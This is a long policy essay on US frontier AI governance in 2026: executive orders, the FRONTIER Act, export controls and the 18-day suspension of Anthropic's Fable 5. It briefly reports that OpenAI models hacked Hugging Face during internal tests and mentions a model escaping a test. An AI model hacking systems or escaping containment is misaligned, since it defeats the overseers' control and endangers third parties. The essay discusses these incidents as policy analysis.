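For months the Trump administration dismissed concerns that AI threatened national security, as Bullock recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). That changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April 2026. Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed on 2 June was less ambitious, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR called the order's voluntary review a "workable starting point".

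The review applies to what the order calls "covered frontier models". Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as covered.
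3. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partners receive the model, so the government may see it well before the public does. The last step gives officials the most influence over results. A bank that gets the model early can fix its software before criminals can use the same model to attack it, and a security company with early access gains an advantage over competitors. The order does not specify how officials should choose who gets early access.

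The tests also cover only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, although it might be more dangerous than a model the scheme covers.

Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it applies only to that section and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have. Ten days after the order, the administration used existing powers against Anthropic's models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge a decision that its model was covered.

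Another problem is that Trump's successor could revoke this order as quickly as Trump revoked President Biden's. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

### Can a secret threshold be a rule?

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, so outsiders do not know the threshold or the terms on which developers submit their models.

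Officials have a reason to keep some of this secret. Publishing detailed hacking tests could show criminals which methods the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do badly on the tests. But these risks justify hiding the test questions, and perhaps the exact score, much more than hiding the procedure. A criminal would learn little of use from a document explaining how to submit a model, who would see it and how soon officials must reply.

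Hayek demanded rules that were "fixed and announced" beforehand. The NSA director's threshold may well be fixed, but nobody has announced it. A developer can ask about a model it is already building, and officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". By then, the developer has probably paid for much of the training. The developer also cannot check whether officials treated a competitor's similar model the same way.

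A defender could reply that the scheme is voluntary. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek applied the rule of law mainly to coercion and allowed officials more freedom in running public services. If a developer can decline the review without consequences, the threshold coerces nobody and Hayek's demand hardly applies. It is doubtful that a developer can do so in practice. The same government buys AI, negotiates over chip exports and can use other laws to restrict a model, so a developer may reasonably worry about refusing.

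The threshold could still be a rule for officials, since it may stop them from changing the test for each company, but it is not a rule for developers in Hayek's sense because they cannot plan around it. The administration could fix much of this problem by publishing the procedure and a general description of the abilities that bring a model under the scheme, while keeping the test questions classified.

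### Two House bills

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both would create general federal duties much like California's and add outside checks. The main differences appear in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary* and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

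| Feature | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who needs a licensed verifier | The same developers | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
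| Maximum penalty for breaking these duties | $1 million per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State laws it would displace | Those that specifically target the development of AI models, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

The FRONTIER Act's tiers fit the ordoliberal view that safety duties should grow with a company's size. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and leaves smaller innovators alone. Although the highest tier covers very few developers, others would enter it as they grew, so the bill is still a general rule. But because it requires revenue as well as spending, it has the same gap as SB 53 for well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell yet.

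The bill would also handle the Hugging Face hack better than SB 53 did. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it caused harm, and would require developers of every size to report it.

#### What would the verifiers decide?

Both bills rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to assess developers' safety. These organisations would have to judge whether a company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

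On a simple calculation, this definition would allow a model that would bring the public $100 billion in benefits but has a one-in-two chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. A fixed limit on risk, of the kind Weitzman's analysis supports for catastrophes, would forbid it. The definition also requires a verifier to estimate a model's total benefit to society, which is the kind of forecast Hayek thought nobody could make.

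Legislators could avoid much of this by asking verifiers a narrower question, such as whether the model exceeds a published limit on help with biological weapons. Without such a limit, verifiers would need almost as much judgement as officials who apply the "safe and secure" licence, though their findings alone would not stop a release. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue a temporary emergency order.

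Verifiers' incentives matter too. The June draft would have made verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, which conflicts with Eucken's liability principle. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

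That gives a verifier a strong reason to report weaknesses. But developers would still choose which verifier to hire, so Wörsdörfer's worry about assessors who depend on the companies they assess would remain. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules and yearly report to Congress on verifiers' independence are meant to limit this problem.

#### Thresholds that could only rise

The FRONTIER Act sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and lets a new official in the Commerce Department change it. The official would have to publish the reasons at least every two years and wait at least 180 days before a new threshold took effect. Unlike the NSA director's classified threshold, this is a rule developers could read and prepare for.

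But the official could only raise the threshold. Under the bill, the threshold should cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and take into account improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. If a developer matched today's frontier with 5 × 10^25 operations, the official could not extend the law to its model, however dangerous it was. Sponsors may have wanted to reassure smaller companies that the law would not spread to them. Letting the official lower the threshold with a year's notice would give those companies time to prepare without making the law less useful each year.

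#### How much state law would disappear?

For three years, the June draft would have displaced any state law that specifically targets the development of AI models. It exempted laws on the use of AI, general laws and the common law, but its scope was still wide. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) notes that existing state law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. The draft would probably have displaced that requirement, which has little to do with catastrophes.

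An AI safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the plan's safety provisions the best yet proposed at the federal level but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make the law harmful overall.

The FRONTIER Act is more proportionate, because it would displace state rules mainly where it supplies federal ones. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as its targets, and it preserves laws that protect children or govern how businesses use AI. California's training-data law would probably survive. The sponsors' summary leaves it unclear whether existing state duties could stay. It describes a ban on "new substantive obligations", which might suggest that they could, but SB 53 was already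 in force and is one of the Act's targets. Congress should settle this in the statute rather than leave it to the courts.

State attorneys general could keep a role under either proposal by choosing to receive developers' reports and help enforce the federal law. A federal administration that disliked enforcement then could not simply ignore violations.

### The Senate talks and the midterm elections

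In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a separate bill. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, attributes these details to a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published the bill's text.

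A duty of care is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so judges or officials would have to decide what it required. The power to block releases would be harder to reconcile with framework-setting unless the bill also specified which test results made a model unsafe. The negotiators disagreed over who should run those tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The choice of who ran the tests would determine whether officials had their own evidence or depended on what companies gave them.

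The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In early December several AI bills were still in committee, on subjects from copyright to "kill switches", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill that this Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce theirs.

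Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), the result could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the differences between state laws. The public seems to want a federal standard. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans thought the country should set safety guardrails for AI. But that question did not offer a choice between SB 53's disclosure duties and the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders wants, so the figure gives legislators little help in writing a law. Trump can also veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

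The FRONTIER Act is probably the best starting point for a compromise because it already has a complete text and sponsors from both parties. Republicans who want national uniformity have a reason to accept federal duties, and Democrats have one to accept preemption if the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces.

### Chip licences, shareholdings and subsidies

While Congress debates general rules, the administration influences the AI industry in other ways. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office under Biden, argued in *The mirage of AI deregulation* (*Science*, January 2026) that the administration regulates AI heavily through tools such as export controls and government shareholdings, while calling its policy deregulation.

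Her argument is strongest for export controls. Published technical limits determine which chips need a licence, and manufacturers can check them in advance. Officials' decisions about granting licences are much less predictable. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

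Those deals were a very pure form of outcome-steering, because the government negotiated a price with particular companies for permission it had been free to refuse. They also raised legal doubts, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 statute forbids fees for export licence applications. In January 2026 the administration turned to a 25% import tariff on certain chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad. Companies have few ways to object, since the same 2018 statute exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review.

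A newer rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, covers remote access to chips. Chinese AI companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries without importing any chips. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's November 2026 summary. It closes this gap and applies to a class of data centres, so it is more general than a letter to Nvidia. But it specifies only when a data-centre owner must apply for a licence. Officials still decide who gets one, and they can treat two similar applicants differently for diplomatic reasons.

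Officials have a better justification for discretion over these sales than in most areas because national security is involved. A buyer's links to a foreign army may be secret, and a published list of acceptable buyers would help smugglers set up companies that fit it. These are reasons to examine individual buyers, but not to charge a share of the revenue, because giving the Treasury 25% of the price does not make a sale less dangerous to the country.

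Government shareholdings create a different problem. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Even so, officials who decide on export licences and tariffs for the whole chip industry now work for one of Intel's largest shareholders. A month later, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Nvidia's chief executive said the administration had no part in the deal, but outsiders cannot easily rule out that companies will invest to please the government. The Freiburg writers wanted a neutral state partly to avoid such suspicions.

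Supporters of government shareholdings reasonably reply that if taxpayers finance a risky factory, they should share in the profits when it succeeds, as Mazzucato has long argued. But a tax on profits would also give them a share, and it would apply equally to Intel's competitors.

Subsidies don't have to involve steering. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip-factory incentives, mostly grants, and officials negotiated each award separately. The act also created a tax credit for 25% of the cost of building and equipping a chip factory, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. A company that spends $10 billion on qualifying costs can claim $3.5 billion, and no official has to decide whether it deserves the money more than a competitor. The credit still favours chipmakers over other industries, and it may pay for factories companies would have built anyway. The June draft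 by Obernolte and Trahan would have taken a similarly open approach to AI research, offering prizes for progress on problems such as chip design and energy efficiency, and computing resources for researchers and small companies.

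## What happened when the US suspended a model, and could a general law do it better?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later a US government order took it off the market. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials had to improvise because Congress had written no law for suspending a model.

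### Eighteen days offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

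On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal letter arrived at about 5:20 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

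Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

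Two weeks of talks led to a partial release on 26 June, when Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter, which it says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time offline at 18 days.

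Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which stopped military contractors from using its models in their work for the armed forces. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It was contesting the label in court when the June order arrived (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

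The government treated OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, more gently. OpenAI showed the model to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released it on 26 June only to a small group of vetted partners. The wider release followed in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that he refused. By Sacks's account, the order was a reluctant last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said Anthropic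 had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

The government also had a good reason to hurry. If criminals or spies could use Fable 5 to attack banks or power grids, every extra day of public access would give them more time to do so. A general regulation, with public notice and comment, could have taken months. The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

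Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the reported method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass. It said that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness, no company could release a new one. It wanted any power to block a model to be "grounded in technical facts" and set out in a statute.

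This was not simply a reaction to losing a product, since Amodei had proposed in an essay earlier in June that the government be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes the essay and similarly concludes that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the details, however, because a demanding standard of proof would make its own models harder to stop.

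### How well did the order work?

Officials issued the order within about a day of Amazon's report, a speed few regulators could match. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the launch and heard no objection, and in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says it had explicit approval. If either account is right, officials missed the chance to act before anyone depended on the model, when stopping it would have been least disruptive. Lifting the order also took much longer than imposing it, because the procedure set no deadline.

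Nobody outside the government can tell whether the order was accurate. Anthropic tested several less capable models and says they found the same vulnerabilities. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone it chose to consult, and the government has not published its own evaluation. Reports that a group linked to China had used the method are also unconfirmed, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that they rest on anonymous sources.

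Even a false alarm can justify a short suspension. Suppose a suspension costs the public $20 million a day, while leaving the model available would cost $1 billion a day if the danger were real. Stopping the model is worthwhile if:

(chance that the danger is real) × $1 billion > $20 million

The break-even chance is 2%. If officials later learn that the chance is only 1%, the expected loss falls to $10 million a day and they should lift the order. At the 2% threshold, 49 out of 50 suspensions would prove unnecessary. Even well-judged suspensions will therefore often look mistaken afterwards, so legislators should concentrate on making unnecessary ones short and cheap.

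The government's reasons were thin and did not match its order. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but he restricted every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that step unprecedented. The letter covered foreigners who posed no threat but not American criminals, who could have misused the same weakness. That gap closed only because Anthropic shut the models off for everyone.

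The order did worst on equal treatment. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first. That could be a principled distinction, but officials did not publish the level or the test results behind it. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the Treasury Secretary he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other laboratories. Given the Pentagon dispute, an unexplained order against Anthropic alone was bound to look like retaliation. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company.

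The GPT-5.6 preview partly answers the charge of favouritism, since OpenAI also had to limit its launch. But it raises the question of how voluntary such limits are. OpenAI accepted them at the government's request, two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its best product. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the June executive order's voluntary process. One person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", though the government has published no conditions for getting a licence.

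Review was weak at every stage. Kessler testified that the letter went through no interagency review and did not need any (S&P Global, 2026). Federal law also exempts most export control decisions from the usual court challenge. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, still sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

That argument has some force. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department had long treated remote use of software as a service that export controls don't cover, and the House had passed a bill in January to change that. The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch, because engineers can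 sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Rozenshtein thinks the department has a stronger case for controlling the weights, but such a control would not have covered ordinary users.

Members of Congress could ask questions but not suspend the order. On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested every model against one standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Under a law with clear criteria, they would not have needed to ask most of these questions.

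### Can general rules include a power to stop a model?

In the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), Hayek accepted that an invasion, a rebellion or a natural disaster may force a free society to give someone powers that nobody should normally have. He also warned that governments have always used emergencies as a pretext for eroding liberty.

His solution was to separate the power to declare an emergency from the power to act on it. In his model constitution, a legislative assembly would declare the emergency, give the government extra powers and decide how far they went and how long they lasted. A committee could grant limited powers until the full assembly met. The assembly could withdraw the powers at any time. Afterwards it could confirm or cancel what the government had done and compensate people who had suffered for the general good.

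The June order failed this test because the Commerce Department identified the danger, chose the remedy, negotiated the conditions and decided when the emergency was over. Hayek's scheme would be clumsy for software flaws, because no legislature can meet every time someone reports one. But a legislature could define in a statute what counts as an emergency and let a court or independent panel confirm that one exists.

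Regulators of drugs and aircraft already suspend products under standing laws. The US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, but must make the decision personally and offer the manufacturer a fast hearing. In 1977, Secretary Joseph Califano suspended approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can also suspend a certificate immediately, and the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to decide whether there is really an emergency.

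| | Drug approval | Aviation certificate | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for immediate action | Imminent hazard to public health | Emergency affecting air safety | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| First review | Expedited hearing | Safety board rules on the emergency within 5 days of a request | None scheduled |
| Later review | Courts | Board decides the full appeal within 60 days, then courts | Courts, on limited grounds |

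The grounds in the first row are all fairly vague. Drug and aviation law work better mainly because somebody checks the decision soon afterwards and the regulator has years of trial data or engineering records to check it against. A regulator that has never examined a model before its release doesn't have comparable records.

A legal power to stop a product also does not guarantee that officials will use it in time. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft while the FAA insisted it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft a day later and kept it grounded for 20 months. During that time it published the changes it would require and invited comments, so Boeing and the airlines knew what a return to service involved.

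### What a better law would contain

A statute could give officials similar power over frontier models and still leave developers able to plan. It would need five parts:

1. **A published trigger.** The law would name the dangers that justify a suspension, such as substantial help with attacks on critical infrastructure. An agency would publish how it measures them, while keeping the test questions secret.
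2. **Evidence.** Officials would have to show that the model can do the dangerous thing and that a real user could get it to do so. They would also run the same test on comparable models, and act against any that failed.
3. **A time limit.** A first order might last 72 hours. Officials could extend it to 14 days with written evidence, and beyond that only with the approval of a court or independent panel.
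4. **Reasons.** The developer would learn on the first day what officials had found and what change would end the suspension. The public would get a summary.
5. **An appeal.** A body outside the agency would hear the developer within days. People at risk from a model could also ask that body to review a decision to leave it on the market, which would meet Lenel's old complaint about German merger law.

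Under such a law, officials could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June. Anthropic would have received the evidence that evening, and testers would have had three days to find out whether other models could do the same. If so, the government would have had to let Fable 5 return or suspend the other models too. If not, Anthropic could have started work on its new filter with a clear target.

The trigger is the hardest part to write. Anthropic is drafting one possible measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much ability the method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion would have directly addressed the dispute in June.

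If testers compare each model only with those already available, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single step scoring highly. A legislature should therefore also use a fixed level of danger. It should have a public body set the levels, because the companies drafting the scores would be the ones facing suspension.

Mayer Brown suggests a route under existing law that would be quicker than waiting for Congress. Once the Commerce Department knows which abilities concern it, it could publish them as a control in a holding category of its export list. Every developer could then see the threshold, which would improve predictability, but the change would not create an independent appeal or settle whether using a model counts as an export.

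Secret evidence makes an appeal difficult but not impossible. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though judges could not review the president's security judgement. An AI statute could also let a judge, or lawyers with security clearance, examine the classified evidence.

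Even with all five parts, a suspension is still an act of steering, because it decides what happens to one model. But the law governing suspensions can be general, and can limit when officials steer and for how long. Such a law would constrain officials more than the EU's AI Act constrains the AI Office's power to withdraw models, and more than the reported outline of the Senate's blocking power would by itself.

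A law that covered only releases would also miss some dangers. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during internal tests, when there was no product to withdraw. To cover such cases, the law would have to let officials halt a test or restrict a model's internet access, subject to the same deadlines and appeals.

### Registers and private regulators

Hadfield's proposed register of frontier models could allow a quick suspension. Business customers would have to check the register, so it could work as an "off-switch" that might take effect within minutes. Foreign developers would also have to register if they wanted those customers. Hadfield first proposed the register in 2023 with the publisher Tim O'Reilly and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the legal scholar who wrote on Landis. Anthropic has since appointed Cuéllar its chief global affairs officer.

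She proposes a similar register for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as signing contracts. Each agent would have a traceable identity, so that people it harmed would know whom to sue. The government could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law, and businesses would then have to stop dealing with it.

A register would have spared officials in June from having to frame a safety concern as a question of nationality. Its main weakness is still the vague ground for suspending a model. Hadfield's example is a developer that discloses a dangerous ability its competitors have not yet tested for. An official who learns of this might suspend one model, all of them or none. Officials might also suspend models more often if doing so were easy and instant. A suspension would have little effect on people who had already downloaded a model and had no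 business customers to answer to.

Her second proposal, which she developed with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, could help supply the missing tests. In a "regulatory market", the government sets goals and licenses private companies to work out how developers should meet them. One goal might be that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Each licensed regulator would design its own tests and requirements, and every developer would have to hire a regulator and stay in good standing with it. The government would suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator whose methods failed to meet the goal.

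Hadfield thinks this would fix two faults in current policy. AI companies and the standards bodies they dominate now decide how much risk is acceptable, although the public should decide that. Governments also lack the knowledge to write technical rules. Under her scheme, elected officials would choose the goals and competing private regulators would look for the best way to reach them. The role she gives competition is close to Hayek's view of it as a way to discover what nobody yet knows.

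Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a private regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government finds that it has failed, and that public agencies can also be captured by the companies they regulate. Her reply depends on two conditions that frontier AI may not meet.

First, the government has to notice when a private regulator is failing. It can count self-driving cars' accidents and compare them with those of human drivers, but there is no similar record for catastrophes that have not happened yet. A lenient regulator might look as successful as a strict one until a disaster happened. The government would need its own testers to check the private regulators' results, and those testers would need much of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply.

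Second, the threat to revoke a regulator's licence has to be believable. With fewer than a dozen frontier developers as customers, only two or three regulators might survive, and revoking one's licence could leave several developers without a regulator. Credit rating agencies are a worrying precedent. Companies that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. None of the three largest agencies lost its federal registration.

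Regulatory markets should therefore work better for businesses that use AI, in hiring or medicine for example, than for frontier developers. There are enough of those businesses to support several regulators, and their mistakes are common enough to measure. For frontier models, private testers could still supply evidence, but a public authority should decide whether to suspend a model.

### Limits agreed between laboratories

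On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

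This is closer to a framework than the June order was. The limits would apply to every participating laboratory, and each would know them before it trained a model. Under the June approach, a developer may not learn that it has crossed a line until it receives a letter. The limits would also apply during development, so they could cover a model that escaped from a test.

The difficulty is finding something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Testers give it a passage and record the probability *p* it assigned to each of the *N* words or word fragments that actually came next:

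perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit would set the lowest perplexity a model may reach before its developer has shown that its safeguards are adequate.

The measure takes little compute, is precise, and improves fairly smoothly as models grow. But on 4 December, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This kind of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can make the model much better at hacking or research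 without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of how models compare with people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans, although those models were far worse than humans at most work. A perplexity limit could therefore become a less accurate proxy for danger over time, as compute thresholds do.

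Enforcement is another problem, because a laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind, as Axios points out in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta acknowledged this pressure in a joint statement and said the tools to coordinate a slowdown do not yet exist. A private agreement would not bind a laboratory that stayed out of it, and it could break competition law. It would also let a few companies decide how much risk everyone else should bear, which is Hadfield's criticism of current policy.

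Legislators could remove some of these objections by adopting the limits in a statute that binds every developer selling in the country. An agency could then suspend the registration of any model that crossed a limit without approved safeguards. Legislators would do better to base the limits on tested abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack or conducting AI research unaided, and to use perplexity only as an early warning that a model needs those tests. Someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, so developers would need a right to reasons, a deadline and an appeal, as they would after a suspension.
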